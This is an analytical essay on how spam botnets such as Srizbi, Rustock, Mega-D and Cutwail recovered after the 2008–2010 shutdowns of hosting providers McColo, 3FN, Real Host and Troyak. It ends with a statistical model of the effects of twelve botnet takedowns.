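Most of the early forecasts were much too pessimistic. Schneier (2008), in *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm*, quotes IronPort's Nilesh Bhandari, who expected spam to return to normal in about a week and then reach a record high over the holidays. One mail administrator commented on Schneier's post on 17 November that the load on their servers had already returned to its previous level. But IronPort's own count was still below half the pre-shutdown level at the end of the month. Martin then predicted record levels for December, but Marshal8e6 and Symantec measured 40 and 80 percent of the pre-shutdown level that month.

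McColo's shutdown removed far more spam than Atrivo's, so there was much more to replace. Spam had recovered in three days after Atrivo's shutdown, which made a week a natural guess for the recovery after McColo's.

Sergeant made the opposite mistake. He told Prince that spam would not return to its old level without Srizbi, to which MessageLabs had attributed half of all spam. It did return to that level, and by January Mega-D was sending more spam than any other botnet.

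Google's forecasts were much closer. Postini at one point expected a return to normal in February, and on 26 January Google said that it would probably take "a few months". Spam reached its old level two months later. The February date is roughly consistent with growth up to late January. Spam had risen from 0.30 to 0.77 of its old level in 76 days, or about 1.2 percent a day, compounded, and at that pace it would have recovered fully around 17 February. Google's January post warned that growth would probably slow as spam approached its old level. Growth slowed to about 0.45 percent a day, and the last quarter of the volume took almost as long to return as the first half of the recovery.

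## How did the McColo botnets get new controllers?

Spam returned to its old level, although Srizbi, the largest botnet at McColo, never properly recovered. Rustock and Mega-D recovered in different ways. Each operator had to rent a server elsewhere and then get the bots to connect to it.

John and colleagues recorded how the bots they ran in their laboratory found their controllers. Rustock, Srizbi and Pushdo bots carried the controller's IP address. Mega-D bots carried a domain name, and Kraken (Bobax) bots computed a series of domain names and tried them until one worked. Whoever controls a domain name can point it at a server anywhere, but an IP address at McColo was useless while McColo was offline.

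Fixed addresses had worked well until then. The laboratory's Rustock bots used the same address for 164 days and its Srizbi bots for 51 days, with no downtime. The operators probably saw little reason to prepare for losing those addresses.

### Rustock and the Saturday reconnection

Rustock had no fallback, and in November Stewart thought its operators might never regain their bots. They got a chance on 15 November, when McColo was briefly back online. Slashdot's *McColo Briefly Returns, Hands Off Botnet Control* reports that the connection lasted about 12 hours. During that time the bots could reach their old controllers, which sent them instructions to use a new server in Russia from then on. FireEye saw infected computers receive these instructions. The new server had a domain name, so the operators could move it again without updating every bot. In January, Stewart told eWeek that Rustock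 seemed to be replacing fixed addresses with domain names.

Trend Micro saw McColo sending as much as 15 megabytes a second to Russian servers that Saturday. What the operators copied is unknown, but it may have included mailing lists. John and colleagues estimated that Rustock's list held 1.2 billion addresses. At 25 bytes each, these would come to 30 gigabytes and take about half an hour to copy at 15 megabytes a second.

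The new instruction reached only some of the bots. Each bot had to contact the controller to receive it, and many of the infected computers were switched off that day, according to Softpedia's *Major Botnet Resurrection Partially Prevented*.

Rustock was sending spam again in the week after the reconnection, according to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection*, but Marshal8e6 said in early December that it had gone quiet again. In Computerworld's *Spam levels climb as criminals replace crippled botnets* (2008), Stewart called reports that Rustock and Srizbi had been resurrected "mostly untrue" and said that each had a couple of variants and "maybe a few thousand bots".

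MessageLabs disagreed in its annual report, which listed Rustock among the botnets that were making up for Srizbi's absence, as quoted in The Register's *Penis pill botnet awakens after McColo shutdown* (2008). The disagreement may come from Rustock's irregular activity. MessageLabs later observed that it often sent spam at full capacity for a short time and then stopped for days, so observers could reach different conclusions depending on the day they looked.

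By mid-January Rustock had about 130,000 bots, compared with 150,000 the previous April, according to Computerwoche's *Researcher two big botnets gone but replacements step up*. If Stewart's December estimate was right, most of these were probably new infections, because bots that had missed the Saturday update were still looking for McColo. Spamhaus had predicted in November that the gangs would have to infect many more computers with malware that did not depend on McColo's addresses. Rustock had a new controller within four days but took about two months to nearly regain its old size.

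### Srizbi's spare names

Srizbi's bots also carried McColo addresses, but many had a domain-generation algorithm, which produced new domain names to try when they could not reach a controller. The operators could work out the same names in advance, register one and point it at a new server without first contacting the bots.

FireEye worked out the rule from the bot's code and began registering the names before the operators could. Fengmin Gong, FireEye's chief security content officer, told Keizer (2008, *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*) that the names changed every three days and that the company had registered "a couple hundred" of them.

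Wolf (2009) explained in *The Day Spam Stopped (The Srizbi Botnet Takedown)* that holding the domain names also gave FireEye the internet addresses of bots looking for a controller. The company identified more than 100,000 users with infected computers and was discussing with Microsoft, VeriSign and the domain registrar Network Solutions how to reach them. Gong saw the registrations as a way to gain time for this cleanup.

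How many names the rule produced is unclear. Softpedia's figure is four a day, while Keizer reports that the operators eventually took the five names in one three-day cycle. Over two weeks, these rates give 56 and about 25 names, both far fewer than FireEye bought. Perhaps different variants of Srizbi generated different lists. FireEye may also have bought some names for later dates, but it can't have bought far ahead, because the operators found free names as soon as it stopped buying.

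### One name against all of them

FireEye stopped after about two weeks because, Gong said, it could not afford to keep registering so many names. The sums were probably modest. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, put the price of a .com or .net name at about $5 to $10 a year. At those prices:

- FireEye's first 200 names: $1,000 to $2,000
- The same rate for a year (5,200 names): $26,000 to $52,000
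- One name for the operators: $5 to $10

These figures are rough because Srizbi's domain names may have cost more, and they leave out staff time. But even a small expense is hard to justify when it has no end date and mostly benefits other people. Gong was already asking how other companies could help pay for such registrations in the future.

If a rule generates *n* names per cycle and each name costs *p*, blocking them all costs the defender *n* × *p* per cycle. The operator needs to buy only one name that the defender missed, for *p*. The malware's author can also raise *n* with a small change to the code. Newer versions of Conficker, a worm that also used generated names, produced 50,000 a day. Stone-Gross and colleagues calculated that buying them all would cost between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year.

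Many bots stop searching once a server gives them a valid reply, so a defender who can imitate the controller needs only a name that the bots try before the operator's. Stone-Gross and colleagues used this method to control Torpig, a botnet that stole banking details, for ten days. It worked because Torpig's operators had not registered all their names in advance and the bots accepted the researchers' server as genuine.

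### Thirteen hours in Estonia

Once FireEye stopped, Srizbi's operators registered the next five names. Late on Tuesday 25 November, two weeks after McColo went offline, bots began connecting to controllers in Estonia. The controllers first installed a new version of the bot with the Estonian addresses built in, then sent a spam template in Russian. Alex Lanstein of FireEye told The Register that the operators were probably testing whether the bots still worked and would have followed with an English template.

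The operators did not have time to regain most of their bots. About 100,000 infected machines could connect to the Estonian servers for about 13 hours, though many were probably switched off. FireEye had counted more than 450,000 stranded bots, so even if all 100,000 connected, the operators regained less than a quarter of them.

The controllers were at Starline Web Services, a very small host in Tallinn, according to Computerwoche's *Estonian ISP cuts off control servers for Srizbi botnet*. Starline cut them off, and by Thursday Hillar Aarelaid, chief security officer of Estonia's computer emergency response team, was satisfied that the sites were closed. Starline's upstream provider, Compic, had a record of hosting malicious software, but Starline seems to have responded to complaints. One controller in Frankfurt was still running when The Register published its report.

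The fallback had worked as designed, and the operators beat FireEye in the contest over domain names, but they then lost their Estonian host. Because they had built that host's addresses into the new version of the bot, it depended on the host much as the old version had depended on McColo.

### What became of Srizbi

Two weeks later, Stewart saw Srizbi bots looking for domain names that nobody had registered. The operators could apparently have regained those bots for the price of a domain name and a server. Stewart told Computerworld that abandoning them was probably a business decision. A botnet shrinks as people clean or replace their computers, and at some point building a new one makes more sense than recovering what is left.

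Different people ran Srizbi's controllers, which had separate pools of bots. Stewart said that some of these people had regained control while others had not. This may be part of the reason accounts of the botnet's fate differ so much.

IBM's security division blamed Srizbi for the rise in spam in early December 2008. According to Stern, the botnet had almost fully recovered by early February 2009, when it was again sending 60 percent of all spam. Microsoft then added Srizbi to the Malicious Software Removal Tool, a program that cleans infected Windows computers, and nearly all the infections disappeared within weeks.

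Most of the other evidence points to a much smaller recovery. Stewart wrote in mid-January that Srizbi had not recovered and might be gone for good. Mori and colleagues, who could distinguish two versions of the bot, saw the older one vanish on the day of the shutdown and never return. The newer version, which had first appeared in late October, came back about two weeks after the shutdown but was less widespread than the older one had been. Perhaps the Estonian controllers had moved some of the older bots to the newer version.

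Of the spam received by the Tokyo company that Mori and colleagues studied, Srizbi sent 6 percent in January 2009, 8 percent in February and 2 percent in March. February's total was about 950,000 messages, or 11 percent of the monthly average between April and July 2008.

The company's mail may not have been typical, but that can't explain the whole difference from Stern's figure. Before the shutdown, Srizbi's share was 30 to 45 percent in Tokyo and at times 60 percent in IronPort's data. If that ratio held, 8 percent in Tokyo would correspond to 11 to 16 percent at IronPort. Stern also reports that total spam fell to its June 2007 level after Microsoft's cleanup, whereas Google's count reached its pre-shutdown level in late March.

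Most likely, a small part of Srizbi returned in late November, sent perhaps a tenth of its former volume over the winter, and largely disappeared after Microsoft's update. Stern agrees with Mori and colleagues on when Srizbi returned and when it finally declined, but their estimates of the size of the return are far apart. A year after the shutdown, Bradley Anstis of M86 Security told eWeek (2009) that Srizbi "has never recovered".

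### Mega-D's return

Mega-D was down for about three weeks. In early December, Marshal8e6 found that its operators had set up new controllers and reconnected with their bots. Mega-D soon accounted for up to 48 percent of the spam in the company's spam traps, which are unused addresses kept only to collect spam. Total spam was then at about 40 percent of September's level, so Mega-D's peak volume was about a fifth of the September level (0.48 × 0.40 = 0.19).

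The domain name in Mega-D's bots may have made this recovery possible. If the operators still controlled the name, they could point it at a new server and wait for the bots to connect. They may have needed the three weeks to find a host, and they were also changing the software. Phil Hay, Marshal8e6's lead threat analyst, told Hines that the bots had been altered "quite substantially" and now used message templates previously seen in Rustock. Hay thought that Mega-D's operators either had copied a rival or were working with Rustock's operators, if the two groups weren't the same people.

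Mega-D kept growing. SecureWorks estimated that it had 120,000 bots in January, up from 35,000 the previous April. MessageLabs, cited in ITBusiness.ca, counted 660,000, which shows how much such estimates depend on the method. MessageLabs also estimated that Mega-D was sending 26.5 million messages a minute, or 38 billion a day. In April, SecureWorks had estimated the botnet's capacity at 10 billion a day.

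Matt Sergeant of MessageLabs said in that article that Mega-D had lost its host before McColo went down. This account is probably incomplete, because Marshal8e6 ranked Mega-D as the second-largest source of spam just before the McColo shutdown. Mega-D may have lost an earlier host and then moved to McColo.

### The other botnets

Cutwail barely needed to recover. John and colleagues found controllers for its installer, Pushdo, in the same address block as those of Srizbi, Rustock and Mega-D, so Cutwail probably used McColo. But Stewart saw Cutwail's output rise soon after the shutdown, which suggests it had enough controllers elsewhere.

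Little is known about how Gheg and Asprox fared immediately after the shutdown. Gheg peaked in January 2009, according to Help Net Security's *Top 10 botnets and their impact*, which summarises MessageLabs' figures for that year, so if it lost controllers at McColo, it replaced them quickly. Asprox was still running in 2011 but was by then a minor botnet, according to SecureWorks' *Spambot Evolution 2011*.

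Bobax, which used generated domain names, was cut off by its own host in December, and Stewart saw no spam from it over the next four weeks. But by the end of 2009 it was sending 13 percent of all spam, so its operators had found new controllers sometime that year.

In the table, sizes for January 2009 and earlier are SecureWorks' estimates.

| Botnet | Fallback | First sign of a new controller | Later size |
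|---|---|---|---|
| Rustock | None | 15 November 2008, in Russia | 130,000 bots in January 2009; 250,000 in February 2011 |
| Srizbi | Generated domain names | 25 November, in Estonia; lost after about 13 hours | Perhaps a tenth of its old spam volume in early 2009; nearly gone by March |
| Mega-D | Fixed domain name | Early December | 120,000 bots in January 2009, up from 35,000 |
| Cutwail | Probably controllers at other hosts | None needed | 175,000 bots in January 2009, up from 125,000 |
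| Gheg | Not known | Not known | 50,000 bots in January 2009 |
| Asprox | Not known | Not known | 5,000 to 30,000 bots in 2011 |
| Bobax (different host) | Generated domain names | Some time in 2009 | 80,000 to 120,000 bots at the end of 2009 (MessageLabs) |

Having a fallback did not determine which botnets survived. Srizbi was nearly gone within months despite its sophisticated fallback, while Rustock, which had none, was the largest spam botnet in the world by 2011. Rustock's operators benefited from McColo's 12 hours back online, but they also kept working on their botnet when they could not reach most of the old bots.

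### Who replaced Srizbi's spam?

IronPort's count rose from 64.1 billion messages a day just after the shutdown to 96.8 billion on 9 December. Stewart still described Srizbi and Rustock as largely inactive that day. If he was right, nearly all of the additional 33 billion messages came from other botnets. Stewart named Mega-D, Cutwail, Kraken and Xarvester, a smaller botnet that had picked up a lot of traffic. Xarvester and Gheg sent some of the same types of spam that Srizbi and Rustock had been sending, which is consistent with customers having moved.

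The nine botnets in SecureWorks' January survey had about 730,000 bots between them. Rustock and Mega-D, the two that had lost their controllers at McColo and rebuilt, had 250,000 of these, about a third. The rest belonged to botnets that McColo's shutdown had affected little or not at all, including Cutwail and Donbot. Donbot had been a minor botnet until recently and now had 125,000 bots.

Counting bots overstates the replacement by rivals, because some bots sent far more spam than others. In John and colleagues' laboratory, a Mega-D bot could send more than 1,500 messages a minute, while Rustock's bots sent spam slowly. MessageLabs attributed 58.3 percent of all spam in January to Mega-D. The company put total spam late that month at 80 to 90 percent of the pre-shutdown level, so Mega-D was sending about half as much as all sources combined had sent before McColo went offline.

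Mega-D, another of McColo's former customers, recovered and did more than any other botnet to replace Srizbi. Sergeant told ITBusiness.ca that it had taken over the spammers who used to rent Srizbi.

Srizbi's operators may also have stayed in the spam business. Sergeant thought they were probably behind Xarvester, because the two botnets built e-mail headers similarly and their messages shared other patterns. Shared code or a shared programmer could also explain the resemblance. Xarvester had existed since at least the start of 2008, so if Srizbi's operators ran it, they probably expanded an existing botnet after the shutdown instead of building a new one. Xarvester was among the top spam botnets in January 2009, but by the end of the year it sent less than 1 percent of all spam.

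## Did later host shutdowns interrupt spam for as long?

The next two host shutdowns, in June and August 2009, mainly hit Cutwail, the botnet that had gained customers when McColo closed. Neither kept Cutwail down for long, and after the second, total spam was back within three days. A third shutdown, in March 2010, cut off controllers of password-stealing malware and had no visible effect on spam.

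### 3FN, June 2009

3FN, legally named Pricewert, was a hosting provider in northern California. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, command servers at 3FN controlled more than 4,500 malicious programs. The company either ignored complaints or moved the customer to another of its IP addresses. The FTC also had chat logs in which senior employees and botnet operators discussed how to configure the operators' botnets.

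Atrivo and McColo went offline because their upstream providers chose to drop them, whereas a judge ordered 3FN's providers to stop serving it and froze the company's assets. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction* (2009) dates the first order to Tuesday 2 June. Google dates the shutdown to 4 June and MessageLabs to 5 June, so the providers may have taken a few days to comply. 3FN never came back. According to the FTC (2010), the court later closed it permanently and ordered it to pay $1.08 million, and a receiver was to sell its servers.

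Google saw spam drop by 30 percent immediately. Marshal8e6 measured a drop of only 15 percent. Its analyst Phil Hay said in SC Magazine's *Pricewert shutdown brought only short-lived drop in spam* that spam could vary that much in a day. Softpedia's *Drop in global spam levels not so significant* (2009) reports that the security company Sophos saw a small decline in its spam traps but could not yet tell it from normal variation.

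Symantec saw no fall, but it measured spam's share of all mail, which was about 90 percent, so even a large drop in spam would change the share only slightly. If legitimate mail stayed constant, a 15 percent fall in spam would lower the share to 88.4 percent, and a 30 percent fall to 86.3 percent.

The companies also disagreed about how much spam Cutwail had been sending, which may explain most of the difference in depth:

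- MessageLabs attributed 45.8 percent of June's spam to Cutwail, according to InternetNews' *Botnet Blight*. If Cutwail lost two thirds of its output, total spam would fall by 31 percent, close to Google's figure.
- Marshal8e6 saw Cutwail's spam fall by nearly 40 percent. For that to reduce the total by 15 percent, Cutwail must have been sending about 38 percent of it.
- Symantec put Cutwail at 8 percent of the botnet traffic it knew of. Even a complete loss would then disappear in the daily swings.

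MessageLabs belonged to Symantec, so the highest and lowest shares come from the same company. The lower one probably counts something other than messages.

### When did spam recover from 3FN?

Marshal8e6 said that total spam was back to normal within a week. Google's own statements conflict. In April 2010, Google wrote that spam had rebounded "in less than a month". But its post of 1 July 2009, quoted by CircleID (2009), said only that spam had climbed 14 percent from the initial drop. Adam Swidler of Postini described this as about halfway back in SC Magazine's *Spam increased in Q2 despite 3FN takedown*. The 14 percent could mean two things:

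- 14 percent of the reduced level: 0.70 × 1.14 = 0.80, a third of the way back
- 14 percentage points of the old level: 0.70 + 0.14 = 0.84, about halfway

Swidler's "halfway" fits the second. To recover in less than a month, spam would then have had to make up the other half of the loss in about three days.

The quarterly averages make that unlikely. If spam had stayed level from 1 April until the shutdown and then averaged 77 percent of that level for the rest of June, the second-quarter average would have been 93 percent of the pre-shutdown level. Google's *Q3'09 Spam & Virus Trends from Postini* (2009) put the third quarter 8 percent below the second, which would be 86 percent of the pre-shutdown level. Spam had been rising until June, so the true figure is probably lower.

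Spam at Postini may have returned to its old level for a few days in July, but it did not stay there. The recovery time for 3FN could therefore be anything from a week to well over a month. 3FN's closure did not necessarily keep spam down all summer, because spam there went on declining into 2010 for other reasons.

### Cutwail's first recovery

MessageLabs and Spamhaus gave very different accounts of how quickly Cutwail recovered. Paul Wood, a MessageLabs analyst, said in The Register's *Spam levels bounce back after botnet takedown* that Cutwail had returned to one third of its original level after a few hours. Spamhaus' *Impact on Cutwail of 3FN shutdown* (2009), which covers spam arriving at one large spam trap, shows that spam from the newer, busier version of Cutwail stopped completely for two periods of more than eight hours each. By 9 June it was back to about a quarter of its old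 volume. Spam from the older version never quite stopped, but it was not recovering either.

The figures of a third and a quarter are close, and much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "recovery". The MessageLabs report, as quoted by InternetNews, said that Cutwail "was able to recover after only a few hours", without mentioning that two thirds of its output was still missing. The timing is also compatible, because the newer version must have come back between its two absences, and MessageLabs could have seen a brief revival that Spamhaus's trap also recorded.

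It is harder to say when the rest returned. In Silicon UK's *Spammers And Botnets Change Tactics*, Matt Sergeant of MessageLabs said that the shutdown disrupted Cutwail for two days and that it then immediately returned to full operation. Hay also said on 9 June, the day of Spamhaus's snapshot, that Cutwail's spam was back up. MessageLabs' figure for the month, 45.8 percent of all spam, supports both accounts. Cutwail would have sent about 23 percent if it had stayed at a quarter of its old volume for the rest of June.

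Spamhaus's trap may have received mail from a part of the botnet that was slow to return. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues studied 13 Cutwail controllers obtained from hosts in August 2010. Cutwail's owners rented these servers to separate clients, who ran their own campaigns, and the most successful clients had address lists that nobody else used. If the business already worked this way in 2009, some recipients would have stopped getting Cutwail spam until the client who targeted them had a new server, while others would have noticed little change.

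Cutwail's operators therefore probably had some controllers working within hours and most of their volume back within one to three weeks. SecureWorks's count of active Cutwail bots fell from more than 400,000 to about 150,000 after the shutdown (Softpedia). The machines that dropped out of the count were still infected, and Spamhaus attributed the revival to new controllers at other providers. Other 3FN customers also moved, and Symantec saw 379 malicious domains switch to other hosts shortly after the shutdown.

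### Real Host, August 2009

Upstream providers disconnected Real Host, in Riga, Latvia, on 1 August 2009. Google again saw a 30 percent drop in spam, but this time it lasted only two days. MessageLabs measured a drop of up to 38 percent over 48 hours, according to Veritas' *Latvian ISP closure dents Cutwail botnet*. Cutwail's activity fell by as much as 90 percent and recovered within days. Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009) reports that total spam recovered in three days.

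Cutwail can't account for the whole drop if, as MessageLabs said, it was sending only 15 to 20 percent of all spam. Losing 90 percent of that would cut the total by 14 to 18 percent. Perhaps MessageLabs measured that share after the shutdown, and Cutwail had been much larger until then. A 38 percent drop would require Cutwail to have sent about 42 percent of all spam, close to the share MessageLabs reported for June. Or the weekend may have exaggerated the drop. 1 August was a Saturday, when people switch off many infected office computers, and a two-day recovery would end on Monday morning. This is a guess, but if it is right, Real Host's closure was less disruptive than the headline figures suggest.

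### Cutwail's slower decline

Cutwail came back quickly both times, but other botnets later overtook it. MessageLabs estimated that Cutwail sent 75 billion messages a day in June 2009. The company's annual report, summarised by Symantec, attributes 8,500 billion messages to Cutwail between April and November, or about 35 billion a day. Global Security Mag reported in September that other botnets were the most active. In the second half of the year, M86 Security (the new name of Marshal8e6) attributed 20 percent of spam to Cutwail and 34 percent to Rustock, according to The Register (2010).

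By August 2010, Cutwail was smaller still. The controllers that Stone-Gross and colleagues studied recorded 87.7 billion delivered messages in 27 days. About 30 percent of attempts succeeded over the longer period that the records cover, and these servers were between half and two thirds of the botnet's active controllers. The calculation is:

- Delivered per day: 87.7 billion / 27 = 3.2 billion
- Attempted per day: 3.2 billion / 0.303 = 10.7 billion
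- Whole botnet: 16 to 21 billion attempts a day

That is about a quarter of MessageLabs' estimate for June 2009, but the two methods differ so much that the ratio is only a rough guide.

The two shutdowns may have contributed to Cutwail's decline, since its customers had just lost service twice in two months and could easily rent another botnet. But Rustock was growing anyway, and customers may have preferred it for other reasons. Total spam at Postini stayed steady for the rest of the third quarter of 2009, so other botnets must have replaced most of the spam Cutwail had stopped sending.

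### Troyak, March 2010

Troyak was an upstream provider for at least six smaller networks that hosted controllers for Zeus, a kit for building botnets that steal passwords. Krebs (2010) reports that criminals bought the kit for $300 to $2,000, so there were many separate Zeus botnets with different owners. Roman Hüssy, a Swiss IT expert, ran Zeus Tracker, a site that counted their active controllers. Troyak's own upstream providers cut it off on 9 March, with these results:

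| Date | Active Zeus controllers | Share of the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2010 | 249 | 100% |
| 9 March | 181 | 73% |
| 10 March | 149 | 60% |
| 11 March | 191 | 77% |
| About 17 March | 180 | 72% |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Provider takedown guts Zeus infrastructure* gives the figures up to 10 March, and CIO's *After weeklong fight, rogue ISP Troyak struggles for life* gives the last figure.

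These counts probably understate how much of Zeus the shutdown reached. In *Are takedowns an exercise in futility?*, Landesman (2010) found that Troyak carried 48.5 percent of the Zeus traffic seen by the web-security company ScanSafe in the first quarter of 2010, so Troyak's controllers must have been busier than average.

Troyak was back online within a day but then lost one provider after another, and by 12 March it was on its fourth set of connections (Prince, 2010, *Zeus Botnet Activity Down but Far from Out*). More than 40 controllers came back online while one of these providers, RTComm, was connecting Troyak. Zeus Tracker warned that the controllers' owners could now copy their stolen data and give the bots a fallback server. Rustock's operators had used McColo's Saturday reconnection in much the same way.

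The following Sunday, Troyak's operators apparently broke into servers in Latvia to connect through an academic network, until Latvian police helped stop them. By Wednesday Troyak was offline again, but a new network in St Petersburg, SAINTVPN, was carrying some of its former traffic (CIO).

The customers depended less and less on Troyak. *RSA Reveals Cyber-crime Infrastructure Behind Zeus Trojan* (Prince, 2010) reported that the security company RSA had found Troyak to be one of five upstream providers serving eight criminal networks. By 16 March most of the malware servers that had used Troyak were working again, through Troyak or other connections. It is unclear when, or whether, the number of Zeus controllers returned to 249.

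Total spam didn't fall. According to Landesman, MessageLabs measured spam at 89.4 percent of mail in February and 90.7 percent in March. One researcher saw spam carrying Zeus stop abruptly on 27 February, but that was ten days before Troyak went offline (Krebs).

### The shutdowns compared

| Shutdown | Measure | Depth | Recovery time | Botnets mainly affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrivo, September 2008 | Total spam (Menn; IronPort) | 10% | 3 days | Not named |
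| McColo, November 2008 | Total spam (Google) | 70% | About 135 days | Srizbi, Rustock, Mega-D |
| 3FN, June 2009 | Total spam (SC Magazine; Google) | 30% | Halfway after four weeks; later given as under a month | Cutwail |
| 3FN | Total spam, Marshal8e6 (SC Magazine) | 15% | Within a week | Cutwail |
| 3FN | Newer Cutwail's spam at one trap (Spamhaus) | 100%, for two periods | A quarter back by 9 June | Cutwail |
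| Real Host, August 2009 | Total spam (Google) | 30% | 2 days | Cutwail |
| Real Host | Total spam, MessageLabs (Virus Bulletin) | 38% | 3 days | Cutwail |
| Real Host | Cutwail's activity (Veritas) | Up to 90% | A matter of days | Cutwail |
| Troyak, March 2010 | Active Zeus controllers (Krebs; Infosecurity Magazine) | 40% | 77% of the old level after 2 days; full recovery not known | Many Zeus botnets |

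### Had the operators learned?

MessageLabs thought that spammers had learned from McColo to keep spare controllers. Its 2009 annual report said that botnets could now recover in hours rather than weeks or months. Some operators had also changed their software. According to Silicon UK, Bradley Anstis of M86 Security told eWeek that operators had begun to put domain names in their bots instead of fixed IP addresses. Sergeant said that Cutwail's bots no longer needed a particular host to find a new controller. He also described a botnet that looked up its controller's address in encrypted form, so that anyone watching the lookup would see a false address (Prince (2010), in *Grading Rogue ISP Takedowns in Botnet Fight*).

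Recoveries appear to get steadily faster from 2008 onwards only if the count starts with McColo, which was the exception. When Atrivo was shut down seven weeks before McColo, spam took three days to recover. MessageLabs wrote at the time that operators could point their bots at a new controller "in a matter of days" (*MessageLabs*, 2008).

Cutwail doesn't clearly show whether operators learned either. It had lost little in November 2008, so there is no earlier recovery to compare with those of 2009. It returned quickly where Srizbi had failed, but the two botnets may have differed just as much before McColo closed.

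Two months after losing 3FN, Cutwail's operators still lost up to 90 percent of their activity when Real Host was shut down. They could evidently switch to other controllers quickly, but they had not spread their normal traffic across several hosts.

In August 2010, the security company LastLine found 30 Cutwail controllers at eight hosts and persuaded some of the hosts to shut down about 20 of the controllers. Krebs (2010) reported that Cutwail's spam fell to "a dribble", but *Spammers Stay Busy Despite Pushdo Botnet Hit* (Prince, 2010) reported that it was recovering by 1 September. Because Cutwail's controllers were now spread across several hosts, shutting down any one host could not have done as much damage as the 3FN shutdown had.

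Some operators also learned less than others from the McColo shutdown. Sixteen months later, Hüssy thought that the Zeus operators behind Troyak had probably not arranged backups, because they trusted their bulletproof hosts to stay online. The number of controllers rose from 149 to 191 when Troyak was reconnected, which suggests that Hüssy was right about at least some of the operators.

### Was McColo simply bigger?

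Spamhaus offered a simpler explanation for why 3FN's closure was less noticeable. McColo had held the controllers of the top five or six spam botnets, while 3FN mainly affected one. This explains the difference in depth well, and it could also explain part of the difference in recovery time. If a shutdown removes a share *d* of all spam, the remaining senders must increase their output by *d* / (1 − *d*) to replace it:

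- Atrivo: 0.10 / 0.90 = 11 percent more
- 3FN or Real Host: 0.30 / 0.70 = 43 percent more
- McColo: 0.70 / 0.30 = 233 percent more

Botnets with some idle capacity could manage the first increase in days. Operators would probably have to infect many more computers to more than triple their botnets' output.

Size can't be the whole explanation, however. In Google's figures, spam closed a 30 percent gap within two days after Real Host. If spam rose in a straight line between Google's data points after McColo, it reached 70 percent of its old level after about 65 days and took another 70 days to close the same gap.

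### Was it Srizbi?

Sergeant said the McColo shutdown had a greater effect because McColo had hosted Srizbi, the largest botnet of the time, and because Srizbi's software recovered poorly after losing its controllers. The software weakness explains the ten weeks better than Srizbi's size does. Cutwail's bots were still available when new controllers came online, so its spam volume could return as soon as they reconnected. Most of Srizbi's bots never resumed sending spam, and other botnets had to grow to replace them.

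Bad programming may not fully explain why the McColo shutdown interrupted spam for longer. Srizbi had a working fallback, and its bots might have returned in November 2008 if FireEye and then an Estonian host had not cut it off. None of the accounts of the 3FN or Real Host shutdowns describes a similar effort to stop Cutwail's bots from reconnecting.

Only one of the five shutdowns caused a long interruption, so there isn't enough data to separate these explanations. That was McColo, which had the most botnets, the largest botnet that failed to recover, and the most determined follow-up. It would be useful to see what happened after the closure of a host with several well-prepared botnets, or of a host with a single large botnet that had no working fallback, but neither occurred between 2008 and 2010.

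The cases are evidence against another explanation, that McColo's shutdown reduced spam for so long because the host stayed closed. 3FN also stayed closed, by court order and with its servers up for sale, but Cutwail was sending spam again within days.

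## Which kinds of takedown kept spam down longest?

Five host shutdowns are too few to show why some interruptions last longer than others. *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2015) applied a single method to twelve takedowns between 2008 and 2013, most of which each targeted a single botnet. After six weeks, the number of computers sending spam was still lower than expected in only three cases. The two largest reductions followed the only two operations in which law enforcement seized the controllers, which is weak evidence that seizure works better.

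### One spam trap, ten years

All the data come from one spam trap, which received more than 127 billion messages from 440 million internet addresses between January 2005 and December 2014. Edwards and colleagues matched the addresses to 260 internet providers in 60 countries, which together served over 80 percent of those countries' major broadband markets.

The paper counted the addresses at each provider that sent spam to the trap on an average day of the week, then divided by the provider's number of customers. A provider with a million customers and 2,000 such addresses would score 0.2 percent. Across all the providers, the figure ranged from 0.00091 to 0.33 percent. Because a provider's customer base barely changes in six weeks, the results show changes in the number of addresses sending spam. They don't measure message volume, although the abstract refers to "spam levels".

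### How the model estimates an effect

These numbers can jump wildly. At one Pakistani provider, the share of customers sending spam rose more than 800-fold in a single week in April 2011. To separate the effect of a takedown from such swings, the researchers built an autoregressive model, which predicts each week's value from the previous one. In simplified form:

ln W(t) = b × ln W(t − 1) + other factors + takedown terms + error

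Here W(t) is the share of a provider's customers sending spam in week t. The other factors include the country's income, spam levels at neighbouring providers and the provider's position in the network. For 2005 to 2010, b is 0.994, so the best prediction for a given week is close to the previous week's value.

Each takedown adds seven terms, one for the week in which it happened and one for each of the next six weeks. A term's coefficient, c, measures how far that week's values were above or below what the model would otherwise have predicted. Because the model uses logarithms, adding the coefficients gives the cumulative change:

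cumulative change = e^(c0 + c1 + … + c6) − 1

Working backwards from the published percentages for McColo gives:

- First week: e^(−0.191) − 1 = −17.4 percent
- All seven terms: e^(0.369) − 1 = +44.6 percent

The number of addresses fell by about a sixth, then rose 75 percent from that low (1.446 / 0.826 = 1.75). Weekly coefficients that are not statistically significant count as zero.

The model accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the data, mostly because one week closely resembles the next. Edwards (2016), in *Evidence-based Cybersecurity*, refitted it 10,000 times, each time on a random two thirds of the providers, and got almost the same results. These checks support the basic model but are weak evidence for the takedown estimates. A takedown term applies to every provider in the same week, so it also includes the effect of anything else that changed everywhere that week, such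 as a holiday.

### The twelve takedowns

Each date is the first in the data after the takedown. "Cut off" means bots lost contact with their controllers, but nobody confiscated the servers.

| Takedown | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 11 November 2008 | Cut off | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa, 24 December 2009 | Controllers taken over remotely | +35.8% | +34.8% |
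| Waledac, 5 March 2010 | Cut off | Not significant | −3.5% |
| Spamit.com, 1 October 2010 | Closed by its owners | Not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab (and Spamit.com), 29 October 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock, 19 March 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood (and Rustock), 16 April 2011 | Cut off | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos, 17 September 2011 | Cut off | +6.4% | +31.6% |
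| Kelihos variant, 1 April 2012 | Cut off | Not significant | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp, 24 June 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
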